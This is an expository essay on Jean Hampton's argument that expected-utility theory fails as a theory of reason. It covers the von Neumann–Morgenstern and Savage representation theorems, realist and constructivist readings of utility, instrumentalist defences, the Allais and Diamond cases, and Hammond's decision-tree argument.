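# Jean Hampton on why expected-utility theory fails as a theory of reason

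## How preferences are turned into utilities, and the question Hampton asked

Expected-utility theory (EU theory) is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome of an option a number, called its utility, and ranks options by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Economists use the theory to predict what people will do, but many philosophers and social scientists also take it as a description of reason itself. In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994), the philosopher Jean Hampton asked in what sense the theory portrays reason and whether it does so successfully, and concluded that it does not. In a later chapter, *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), she argued that the theory fails because its structure is "too consequentialist". In EU theory, an option's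 value depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Hampton was born in 1954, studied at Harvard under John Rawls, wrote an influential book on Hobbes and became professor of philosophy at the University of Arizona. She died in Paris on 2 April 1996. Christopher Morris, in the obituary *Jean E. Hampton* (1996), counts the 1994 article among several essays in which she attacked the common views that reason serves only as an instrument for getting what we want and that what we have reason to do depends on our own attitudes. The article came out in *Economics and Philosophy*, whose editorial board she sat on. The essays led to a book, *The Authority of Reason* (1998). She died before finishing it, leaving two chapters as sketches, and Richard Healey edited the manuscript for publication.

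### From preferences to numbers

For an option *a* with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the expected utility is

EU(a) = p(o₁) × u(o₁) + p(o₂) × u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ) × u(oₙ)

where p(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the option, and u(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60%. Staying dry while lugging an umbrella has utility 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she should take it.

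The arithmetic is easy, but explaining where the 5 comes from is hard. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli argued that people get less satisfaction from an extra coin the richer they are, so a gambler should maximise expected satisfaction rather than expected money. He proposed that the utility of a person's wealth is its logarithm. But satisfactions differ from person to person, and Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that it is far from clear that people can find their exact utilities by looking inward.

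John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way around this in 1944 by starting from preferences alone. Their agent compares lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The outcomes need not be money, and the prize in one lottery may be a ticket for another. In the usual modern statement of their theory, the agent's preferences have to obey four axioms.

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
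2. Transitivity. If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then she likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity. If she prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M. This rules out a prize so wonderful, or a disaster so terrible, that no probability however small could be worth trading against it.
4. Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.

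The last of these causes most of the trouble, since people break it in ways that can look quite reasonable.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility by u is at least as high. Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem. It shows that she can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that she calculates anything, or that no other description would fit her choices equally well. Johanna Thoma stresses this last point in *Decision Theory*, where she says that further argument is needed to show that the numbers in this particular description match the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

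Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, and B to C, and we want to assign each a utility. We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, though any two numbers would do as long as A's is larger. She then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise. If the chance of A is 99%, she takes the lottery, and if it is 1%, she takes B. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 70%, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she is indifferent between the lottery and B, the utility of B must also be 0.7.

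That one figure determines many of her other preferences. Suppose she has to choose between a 40% chance of B (otherwise C) and a 25% chance of A (otherwise C). B is worth the same to her as a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), so by independence she can substitute that chance for B in the first lottery without changing the lottery's worth. The first lottery is then equivalent to a 28% chance of A, because 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A 28% chance of A beats a 25% chance, so she must prefer the first lottery. The expected utilities, 0.28 and 0.25, rank the lotteries in the same order. The proof works the same way. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced to a single chance of getting A rather than C, and on this scale that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

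The figure 0.7 was derived from the agent's comparison of B with the lottery, so it did not produce her preferences. An observer can then use it to work out what she must prefer in cases she has not yet considered, if she is to keep to the axioms. But the figure is only a convenient record, and his conclusions rest on her other preferences together with the axioms.

Other numbers would work as well as 0.7. If we multiply all three utilities by 10 and add 5, A, B and C get 15, 12 and 5. The new scale represents the same agent equally well, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, so B is still level with the 70% lottery. In general, we can multiply the utilities by any positive number and add any number. Mathematicians say that the function is unique up to a positive linear (or affine) transformation. Ratios of utilities therefore have no meaning. A has three times the utility of C on the second scale,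 but not on the first, where C's utility is 0. Ratios of differences do stay fixed. The difference between A and B is 3/7 of the difference between B and C on both scales, and on every other permissible one.

The order of the outcomes alone would not be enough. The numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 also put A above B above C, but they describe a different person, who would give up B for anything better than an even chance of A. In the umbrella example, the Stanford entry replaces the walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2, which keep the outcomes in the same order. Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the recommendation changes from taking it to leaving it.

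Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Ten years later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage derived those from preferences too. His agent chooses among acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to each state the world might be in. Buchak retells his example of a cook who is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet and isn't given a probability that the egg is good. If the egg is good, breaking it yields a six-egg omelet; if it is rotten, the whole omelet has to be thrown away.

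Her preferences between bets still reveal how probable she thinks it is that the egg is good. Suppose she would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. Since the prizes are the same, she must think a good egg more likely than heads. Comparisons with other events, some more likely than heads and some less, narrow down the probability. Savage showed that if her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, which include a relative of independence called the sure-thing principle, they determine both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. The probabilities are unique, while the utilities are again unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

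Savage's result is stronger, but it requires stronger assumptions. The agent must have preferences over acts that bring about the same outcome in every state of the world. In Thoma's example, one such act makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. It is hard to say what such an act would be, let alone how anyone would rank it against the others.

### What the numbers might mean, and what people do with them

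Neither theorem settles what a utility is. On a realist reading, utility measures something in the agent that exists independently of the representation. The early utilitarians thought it was pleasure. As Thoma notes, this is a problem for a theory of rational choice, because a person who must maximise her own expected pleasure can never rationally make a sacrifice for someone else. Modern realists therefore tend to speak of strength of desire, since a person can strongly desire someone else's happiness. For a realist, the 70% in the example is evidence of how strongly the agent wants B compared with A and C, much as the height of a mercury column is evidence of temperature.

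On a constructive reading, utility is only a numerical description of preferences, and "B has utility 0.7" is another way of saying that she is indifferent between B and the 70% lottery. Thoma calls this view constructivism and cites Savage as someone who presents his theory this way. The two readings differ most clearly over an agent who violates the axioms. A realist can say that she has utilities and fails to maximise them, but on the constructive reading she has none, since no function represents her preferences.

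Writers in this literature use terms differently. Buchak uses "formalism" for the view that utility refers to no real entity, and "constructivism" for the broader view that preferences define utility. Her constructivists include functionalists, who hold that utility is a real psychological state defined at least partly by its role in preference. Thoma classifies views on which utility is psychologically real as realist, even if preferences help to define it. Her classification is better for Hampton's question, which is whether there is anything for the utility number to measure.

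How much the choice of reading matters depends on what the theory is used for. An economist who wants to predict how much insurance people will buy can treat utilities as merely a way of recording preferences, provided the predictions are right. Hampton describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theory as "purely predictive" in this sense. When the theory is used normatively, it supplies a standard, and someone who falls short of it has chosen irrationally. Wrong predictions do not refute a standard. The Stanford entry grants that the theory predicts many real choices wrongly but adds that this does not settle how people should choose.

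Thoma distinguishes both of these from an action-guiding use, in which the agent consults the theory while deciding what to do. A theory that is correct as a standard could still be a poor guide. If most people are bad at calculating expected utilities, for example, they may come closer to the choice that meets the theory's standard by following a rule of thumb. The choice of reading clearly matters for the action-guiding use, since it is not obvious what an agent could learn from numbers that merely represent the preferences she already has.

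### Two accounts of the theory as a theory of reason

Hampton's question arises once people use expected-utility theory for purposes other than prediction. She found two answers among those who had done so, and called them "strikingly different".

She takes one of them from David Gauthier, the philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational choice. On his account, EU theory implements the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. Hampton had already set out that idea at some length in *Rational Choice and the Law* (1992). She wrote there that rational choice theorists generally follow David Hume. They hold that a person's basic ends come from her desires and emotions, and that she cannot use reason to criticise them. She can use it to criticise only the ends she has adopted as means to something else. If a man wants money so that he can sail round the world, he can learn by reasoning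 that the money will not get him there, but not that he is wrong to want to sail.

EU theory seems to fit this picture well. Utilities represent what the agent wants, probabilities represent how likely each option is to bring it about, and the formula identifies the most promising means. The theory also covers cases where a person has many preferences and cannot satisfy them all, which plain talk of means and ends does not address. In her book, Hampton calls a theory of reason that determines what to do in such cases a "global" instrumental theory.

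In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) holds that an agent chooses rationally when she maximises her utility, which measures her considered preferences. These preferences show in her attitudes as well as her choices, and rest on adequate experience and reflection. Some economists instead infer preferences from behaviour alone.

Hampton finds the other answer suggested in Savage, and she also cites Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). On this account EU theory is a "formal", noninstrumental characterisation of how we reason. Thoma's description of the constructive reading gives an idea of what that could involve. The theory requires an agent's preferences to obey the axioms, which means they must cohere with one another, whatever they are preferences for. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has gone wrong regardless of what her aims are or whether she has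 chosen good means to them.

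## Can a theory that only represents preferences tell anyone what to do?

Both accounts treat EU theory as a source of requirements, so that someone who fails to maximise expected utility has gone wrong, either in choosing means to her ends or in how her preferences fit together. But on the constructive reading, the theory only describes what she already prefers, and it is hard to see how such a description could require anything of her. This difficulty can be reconstructed as a five-step argument, though the wording is not Hampton's.

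1. An agent has utilities only if her preferences obey the axioms.
2. If they do, she already prefers the option with the highest expected utility, because the numbers merely record her preferences. Telling her to prefer it adds nothing.
3. If they do not, no utility function represents her, so there is no expected utility for her to maximise.
4. The only requirement left is to obey the axioms. It rules out certain combinations of preferences, whatever they are preferences for, and does not identify any action as a means to anything.
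5. An instrumental theory of reason does not judge ends, so it can support the axioms only if people who break them do worse at getting what they want, and that needs a separate argument.

Meacham and Weisberg explain the middle step of this argument in *Rejecting Representationalism*. If utilities are defined as the numbers a representation theorem delivers, a norm of maximising utility does not apply to people who have no utilities, and everyone else satisfies it automatically. Most people probably have none, since psychologists have repeatedly found subjects whose preferences violate transitivity and independence.

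An older version of the complaint concerns what a preference is. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, takes it from Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools*, which Hampton also cites. Some economists hold that preferring one thing to another means choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. If so, Sen observed, a person can hardly avoid maximising her own utility unless she is inconsistent. Hubin thinks that, on this view, even inconsistency is no exception. He imagines a spa where customers pay a dollar to enter any room. Arnold pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then pays to get back into the jacuzzi. He behaves just like someone with cyclic preferences who pays for every swap and ends up with what she had at the start. Nobody thinks Arnold is irrational, because he wanted a turn in each room. If preference is only behaviour, we can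 always describe the person with cyclic preferences in the same way, so nobody ever fails to maximise.

Hubin compares such a theory to the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and so commands only what his subjects will do anyway. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one that evening at about twenty to eight. His commands are poor guides because he adjusts them to the behaviour he expects, not simply because nobody can disobey them. A norm can guide someone even when he has no chance to violate it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the electric shocks were fake, so a participant who refused to give one could not have harmed anybody by giving it. But if he refused because he would not harm an innocent person, Hubin says, the norm against doing so still guided him. Utilities on the constructive reading are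 poor guides for much the same reason as the king's commands, since whoever assigns them adjusts them to the agent's preferences.

Hubin blames all this on the behaviourist definition of preference, not on the instrumental theory of reason. Gauthier can agree, because he thinks preferences show in attitudes as well as choices. A dieter who prefers to skip dessert and then eats it has acted against her preference, and an instrumentalist can criticise her for that. But this criticism doesn't use utilities, and it doesn't explain what would be wrong with her preferences if they broke the axioms.

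### What each account has to add

Gauthier needs that explanation because he wants EU theory to express a purely instrumental conception of reason. That conception still allows limited judgement of ends. According to Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, reason may favour one end over another when the choice affects how far we attain our ends. So an instrumentalist could defend the axioms by showing that people who break them do worse by their own standards, as money-pump arguments try to do.

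In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma doubts that such arguments can establish everything EU theory requires, because a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects may help define her ends. Someone may hate having her child's schooling depend on a bet, whatever the outcome. If she pays to get out of the bet, she gets something she wanted. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality is more permissive than EU theory.

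The account suggested by Savage avoids this problem because it is not meant to derive the axioms from means and ends. Its defenders must instead explain why coherence among preferences matters. One explanation Thoma reports is that EU theory expresses what it takes to have coherent ends at all. This is quite convincing for transitivity. If a woman's preferences run in a circle, we cannot say which option she is after, so no means could be the best one for her. The explanation is less convincing for independence, because a person can violate that axiom and still rank every option she faces from best to worst.

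### Is maximising a further goal?

In her 1992 paper on rational choice and the law, Hampton had asked where the demand to maximise comes from. She was criticising Jules Coleman, a legal philosopher who wanted to justify markets, and much of the law that supports them, to citizens who disagree about morality. In *Risks and Wrongs* he proposed to do this by appealing to rationality alone, and the basic part of his conception of rationality was that individuals maximise expected utility.

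But Coleman conceded that theorists who say people ought to maximise utility, in the sense of satisfying their preferences, attribute to them an end generated by reason rather than by those preferences. Hampton asked whether this attribution was then "motivated by some kind of an ethical norm defining human good". If it is, citizens can question or reject the norm, and Coleman cannot use it as neutral ground between them. Hampton accepted the norms behind his argument and asked only that he recognise them as norms.

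The argument depends on a premise that Coleman supplied and that Hampton herself called controversial. To see its appeal, suppose that a man wants to sail round the world, keep his house and see his children. None of these is a desire to satisfy his preferences, taken together, as fully as possible. If he sells the house and goes, an adviser who calls him irrational for giving up more than he gained is applying a standard that none of those desires contains. A follower of Hume would answer that this standard adds no new goal, because maximising is only pursuing all one's goals at once and giving each the importance one attaches to it.

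Hampton worked out a defence of this kind herself. In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* she recalls defending EU theory as a "global" instrumental theory in the previous chapter of her book. We can reconstruct the idea with an example. A woman wants to visit her sister abroad and also wants to save money. Under the plain rule "take the means to your ends", she should buy the ticket, because that is the means to the visit, and should not buy it, because that is a means to saving. To decide, she has to consider how much she cares about each end and how likely the visit is to happen. EU theory derives a single verdict from these considerations, which all come from her, so reason adds no end of its own. The axioms are just the conditions under which many preferences yield one verdict.

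This is the best case for the instrumental account, and it much weakens the complaint against Coleman. A person with several ends needs some way of combining them, but she need not combine them as EU theory requires. The woman might always choose whatever gives her the best chance of seeing her sister, and consider money only to break ties. No saving, however large, would then make up for the slightest drop in that chance. Her preferences would violate the continuity axiom, yet she would consistently take the means to her ends. Hampton also concluded that the strategy fails, though her reason was that people violate some of the axioms in ways that seem quite reasonable.

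### Using the numbers in a new case

A defender of the constructive reading can reply that constructed utilities are still useful. Suppose the agent whose utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0 must choose between B for certain and a bet on a die. The bet gives her A on a one or two, B on a three, four or five, and C on a six. Few people could make this choice by consulting their feelings. The bet's expected utility is 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0, or about 0.683, which is less than 0.7, so she must prefer B to satisfy the axioms.

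She has learned something from the calculation, so the claim that telling her to maximise adds nothing was too strong. It holds only for an agent who already has a preference between every two options, as the completeness axiom requires. Real people form their preferences as they go, and they can extend the ones they have to new cases.

The guidance is conditional, however. Suppose she sees the result and still prefers the bet. Under the axioms, this preference is inconsistent with her judgement that B is worth a 70% chance of A, but it doesn't follow that she should give up the preference. She might decide instead that B is worth only a 60% chance of A. The bet then scores about 0.633 against 0.6 for B, and she is consistent again. (The bet scores higher whenever the utility of B is below two thirds.) Her reason for dropping one judgement and not the other has to come from outside the axioms.

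### Constructivists who accept the conclusion

Some constructivists accept that the theory amounts to no more than its axioms. Thoma names James Dreier and David Velleman as defenders of this view. In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier admits that decision theory has no agreed interpretation and that "utility" and "preference" have no single clear meaning, but he hopes the theory can at least partly account for practical rationality. He is attracted to Humeanism and thinks that if Humeans are right, decision theory must play a very large part in their account.

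Dreier's answer to one technical problem fits this outlook. An agent whose preferences seem cyclic can reply that they are not, because "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. If theorists let her draw such distinctions freely, nothing she does will break transitivity, and the axioms will not constrain her. Thoma reports that Dreier would distinguish two outcomes if and only if an agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. This rule refers only to preferences. A rule that distinguished outcomes only when the difference was worth caring about might be stricter, but it would require judging ends, which Humeans want to avoid.

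Velleman (1993) argues that an agent has reason to obey the axioms because doing so makes her intelligible to herself. If her preferences form a coherent pattern, she can understand what she is doing as the pursuit of something, whereas a person who keeps paying to go round in a circle may have no idea what she is doing. This explains why someone should care about the pattern of her preferences as well as about getting what she prefers. However, it helps the formal account more than Gauthier's. If a person does not care about understanding herself, an instrumental theory gives her no reason to obey. If she has a reason anyway, then reason does set at least one end, much as Coleman conceded. Obeying the axioms is also not the only way to be intelligible, since the woman who puts seeing her sister before any amount of money breaks one of them and can still explain herself.

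### If utilities are real

Realists do not face the original dilemma, since on their view an agent who breaks the axioms still has utilities. Richard Jeffrey, for example, called utilities desirabilities and took them to be degrees of desire. Thoma remarks that if utilities express an agent's ends, maximising their expectation sounds like a natural requirement of instrumental rationality. That suits an account like Gauthier's. But a realist still has to explain why an agent should maximise the expectation rather than combine desires and probabilities in some other way, and cannot use the representation theorem to do so.

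Suppose we could measure desires directly, and found that an agent wants A with strength 1, B with strength 0.6 and C with strength 0. She is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), because she dislikes risk. Her preferences may still obey every axiom, in which case the theorem will represent her with a utility of 0.7 for B. By the realist's standard she has made a mistake, since the lottery has an expected strength of 0.7 and B has only 0.6. He may be right, but he cannot use the axioms to show it, because she has not broken any.

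Meacham and Weisberg argue that a gap of this kind undermines the usual way of justifying the norm. On that justification, our preferences ought to obey the axioms, and anyone whose preferences do so can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, so we ought to be expected-utility maximisers. They object that a thing can be represented as something it is not, as when a cash machine is represented as a tireless bank clerk. They also describe a man called Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of single malt in front of him but pours it down the sink. So long as his behaviour fits that of some puritanical maximiser, the argument gives us no grounds for calling him irrational.

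To close the gap, a theorist has to assume that the utilities in the representation are the ones the agent really has. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unjustified as a claim about psychology, since many different states of mind could lie behind preferences that obey the axioms. If the theorist makes it true by definition, the norm becomes trivial again. He can make the weaker claim that we ought to act as if we maximised expected utility, but this repeats his initial assumption that our preferences ought to obey the axioms, so he did not need a theorem to reach it.

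A constructivist might object to the whisky example that Jones's preferences settle what he wants most, so if he prefers to pour the whisky away, drinking it cannot be what he wants most. But she then has to deny that Jones could fail to take the means to his end in what looks like the simplest possible way. Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend the norm the way people defend ethical claims, by weighing its pros and cons and comparing it with considered judgements about cases. A norm supported in this way may well be correct, but it is not the neutral ground that Coleman was looking for.

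### The authority of instrumental norms

Even if someone showed that EU theory describes the best way to pursue our ends, one could still ask why anyone must take the means to her ends at all. In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton holds that understanding instrumental reasons requires appealing to objective authority, the feature of morality that many philosophers find suspicious.

The 1992 paper already contains part of the argument. J. L. Mackie rejected inherently prescriptive entities because science had never discovered any and because they seemed too strange to be real. As Hampton reads them, he and Gilbert Harman thought that norms of reason could survive such scepticism because those norms reduce to matters of fact. She agreed with Coleman that no such reduction is possible. She then asked why a philosopher who accepts norms of reason as norms should deny that there are moral norms,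 since most sceptics object to norms as such rather than to what moral norms require.

Mintoff (1998), in *Defending Instrumental Reason*, answers Hampton's articles on instrumental reasoning by comparing it with deduction. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, ought to conclude that the match is off or give up one of those beliefs. Few people find this "ought" mysterious, and Mintoff holds that the normativity of instrumental reasoning is no more problematic. He also argues that we can explain how instrumental norms motivate people in the same naturalistic way we explain how deductive norms do.

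Hampton could have accepted the comparison and drawn the opposite conclusion. She argues in her book that objectivity in ethics is no different from objectivity in science, and that the scientific view of the world itself depends on objectively authoritative reasons. If the norms of logic also have that authority, instrumental norms share the standing of logic but depend just as much on objective authority. Mintoff therefore needs a naturalistic account of why we ought to reason deductively, not only of why we do. Hubin resists the demand for foundations altogether. Critics say that instrumentalism explains only how reasons pass from ends to means, so there must be further reasons for the ends themselves, but Hubin thinks these critics have misunderstood the theory's purpose.

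The comparison with deduction is also weaker for the axioms than for the simple rule of taking means to ends. Like logic, the axioms do not determine which of a person's conflicting judgements she should give up. But holding inconsistent beliefs is wrong because they cannot all be true, and preferences that break independence have no such obvious defect. A woman may prefer tea to coffee, yet prefer a coin toss between coffee and cake to one between tea and cake. She can take the tea when offered the two drinks and the toss with coffee when offered the two tosses, and so get what she prefers both times.

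## Does expected-utility theory leave out things it is reasonable to care about?

The woman who switches between tea and coffee breaks independence for no apparent reason. Hampton's objection in *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* starts from people who break it for reasons many of us share. Their violations count against EU theory both as a description of our reasoning and as a standard for it. But she argues that the more important lesson for moral philosophy is that the theory is "too consequentialist" in structure.

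The term comes from ethics. Roughly, a consequentialist holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are, while a deontologist thinks that breaking a promise, for example, can be wrong even when it would produce better results. EU theory is neutral in this dispute. It does not specify which outcomes are good, and a complete egoist can obey every axiom. It is consequentialist only in the sense that an option's value comes from its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* (2025) calls a similar assumption "utility-based consequentialism" and finds it in both von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and Savage's.

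Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks that decision theory only superficially resembles consequentialist moral reasoning and that its central tenets should not deter deontologists. In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek (2001) defends consequentialism as a minimum requirement of instrumental rationality, meaning that outcomes always play some part in making an action rational, though other considerations may too. Hampton could accept this, because she objects to a theory in which only outcomes matter.

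### The cases of Allais and Diamond

In her 1994 article, Hampton cites the economists Maurice Allais and Peter Diamond, who each described a well-known case of this kind. The explanation below of how their cases support her charge is a reconstruction.

In 1953 Allais asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Mongin, in *Expected Utility Theory* (1997), reports that the majority took the certain 100 in the first question and the chance of 500 in the second, and that Allais thought they could have good reasons for this. If someone who chooses this way is maximising expected utility, her first choice means that

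u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

and if we subtract 0.89 × u(100) from both sides,

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

Her second choice means that

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0)

and if we subtract 0.89 × u(0) from both sides,

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100).

This contradicts the result from her first choice, so no utilities fit both.

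Suppose a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize. In each question, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option she takes (100 million in the first question, nothing in the second). The other eleven tickets work the same way in both questions: the safer option pays 100 million on all of them, while the riskier one pays 500 million on ten and nothing on ticket 100. Independence requires her to ignore the first 89 tickets and so to choose the same way both times. But she may think those tickets matter. In the first question they make the safer option a certainty, so if she gambles and draws ticket 100, she has given up a guaranteed 100 million. In the second she would probably have won nothing whichever option she took.

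Diamond's case, from 1967, concerns fairness. He was criticising John Harsanyi, who had assumed that society's preferences among lotteries obey EU theory. Segal presents the case in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* with a single kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben. A doctor is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than simply pick one of them. If giving the kidney to either patient has utility *k*, the expected utility of the toss is ½*k* + ½*k* = *k*, so EU theory requires the doctor to be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking either patient. Independence gives the same result directly. Since she is indifferent between Ann and Ben, she must remain indifferent when we mix each option half and half with "Ben gets it". The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second just gives Ben the kidney.

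The doctor tosses the coin because it gives each patient an equal chance. That equality is a feature of how she allocates the kidney, regardless of who gets it. Diamond's case therefore fits Hampton's charge better than Allais's does, since the doctor need not have any special attitude to risk.

### Putting regret and fairness into the outcomes

The usual defence of EU theory is that these descriptions of the outcomes leave something out. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an outcome is supposed to settle everything the agent cares about. By that standard, winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is a different outcome from winning nothing in Allais's second question. If plain "nothing" has a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1, 500 million 1.2, and "nothing, with regret" −2, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, just below the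 1 for taking the certain 100 million. In the second question, the chance of 500 million has an expected utility of 0.12 and the chance of 100 million 0.11, so both of the common choices maximise expected utility. Similarly, the doctor can assign a higher utility to "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" than to "Ann gets the kidney because I picked her".

If this works, EU theory does not forbid caring about fairness. One problem is that it only helps people who actually feel regret, or something like it. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma points out that we can imagine an agent who cares only about money and still chooses as Allais's subjects did. She is irrational according to EU theory, but it isn't obvious that she has chosen bad means to her end.

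Another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher John Broome, is that the theory now requires preferences about impossible acts. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is an outcome, Savage's theory requires the doctor to rank an act that produces it however the coin lands. No such act is possible, because a toss that Ann wins however the coin lands is not fair.

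The remaining problem is triviality, which Dreier also faced with cyclic preferences. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, the axioms rule out almost no preferences, so we need a rule for telling outcomes apart. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit starts from the everyday idea that people want things for their properties, so he counts outcomes as different when they differ in a property the agent cares about. Dreier requires only that the agent actually prefer one of them in some circumstances.

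All three rules let the doctor treat a fair toss as part of the outcome, provided she cares about fairness. They give different results when a preference is odd. Suppose she would rather toss a silver coin than a copper one, though she can't name anything about silver that appeals to her. For Dreier, her preference is enough to make the outcomes different. For Pettit, they differ only if the silver toss has some property she cares about. For Broome, they differ only if it is rational to care which metal the coin is made of. If it isn't, they count as the same outcome, and she must be indifferent between the two tosses.

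Broome's rule allows the axioms to exclude some preferences, but applying it requires judging what it is rational to care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson describe normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Broome's rule brings that question back. He argued in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?*, which Hampton cites, that without such judgements even the transitivity requirement is empty. Dreier and Pettit avoid these judgements, but then the axioms constrain only people who do not care about the difference in question. This is a serious problem for an account like Gauthier's, which needs axioms that exclude some preferences but cannot judge people's ends.

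Some theorists have tried to accommodate such concerns more systematically. According to the Stanford entry on rivals to EU theory, Richard Bradley and Stefánsson let the desirability of an outcome depend on what would have happened otherwise. Winning nothing can then bother an agent more when she could have had a sure thing, and a similar treatment covers Diamond's case. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley proposes that chances themselves can have diminishing value. If a half chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as the certainty of one, giving Ann and Ben a half chance each is worth more in total than giving Ann a certainty and Ben nothing. The doctor then has a reason to toss the coin. But this treats chances as valuable in their own right, which changes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory considerably.

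### Hammond's argument from decision trees

A defender of independence can also argue for it directly from choices people make over time, as the economist Peter Hammond did in 1988. His argument uses decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes, with a consequence at the end of each branch. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of the theorems, which an AI model wrote and Hammond praised. The main premises of Hammond's argument are as follows.

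1. Consequentialism. If two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
2. Consistency. What an agent should do at any point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead of her.
3. Unrestricted domain. The first two premises apply to every finite tree.

Hammond proved that anyone who satisfies all three has complete and transitive preferences that obey independence. If her choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, she maximises expected utility. His premises let regret, or even the process of deciding, matter only as part of the consequences, so the problem of describing outcomes remains.

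Thoma applies the argument to Allais's case, using an example adapted from the economist Mark Machina. An agent called Frieda first learns whether the winning ticket is among the first 89 or the last eleven, and has a choice only if it is among the last eleven. She then faces the same decision in both questions, between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Consistency requires her to decide the same way in both. Suppose she takes the certain 100 million. In the second question, this gives her an 11% chance of 100 million overall, although at the start she preferred the 10% chance of 500 million and could have had it by choosing differently later. This violates Hammond's consequentialism, because her choice has changed with the shape of the decision tree.

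Edward McClennen answers with what he calls resolute choice, in which an agent picks the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out. Frieda would take the certain money in the first question and the gamble in the second, even though the choices in front of her are identical. In doing so, she keeps to Hammond's consequentialism and gives up consistency.

The doctor has to do something similar. Suppose the coin favours Ann. If the doctor considers only what lies ahead, she can either give Ann the kidney or toss again, and since she prefers a toss to picking someone, she tosses again and never stops. A sensible doctor stops because a fair toss has already taken place. Verbeek argues that preferences like these, which he attributes to a character called Mom, violate one of two consequentialist assumptions: that choice depends only on what lies ahead, and that considerations irrelevant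 to the agent's values should not determine her choices. A critic of consequentialism will not be troubled by a violation of the first, since a promise also binds someone because of something that happened in the past.

In a more worrying version of the argument, Frieda loses money for certain. Before the draw for the second question, someone offers to bind her to the gamble for a small fee. She expects to take the certain 100 million if she gets the choice, so she pays. Whatever ticket comes up, she is worse off by the fee than if she had refused the offer and then chosen the gamble.

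Thoma replies with a dilemma about Frieda's ends. If they include her attitudes to uncertain prospects, she does what best serves her ends at each moment, and we cannot fault her for failing to serve the ones she had earlier. If her ends concern only outcomes, paying the fee is a mistake. But then instrumental reason doesn't require her to follow her later preference for the certain money, because that preference isn't one of her ends. She can refuse the offer, take the gamble when the time comes, and go on violating independence.

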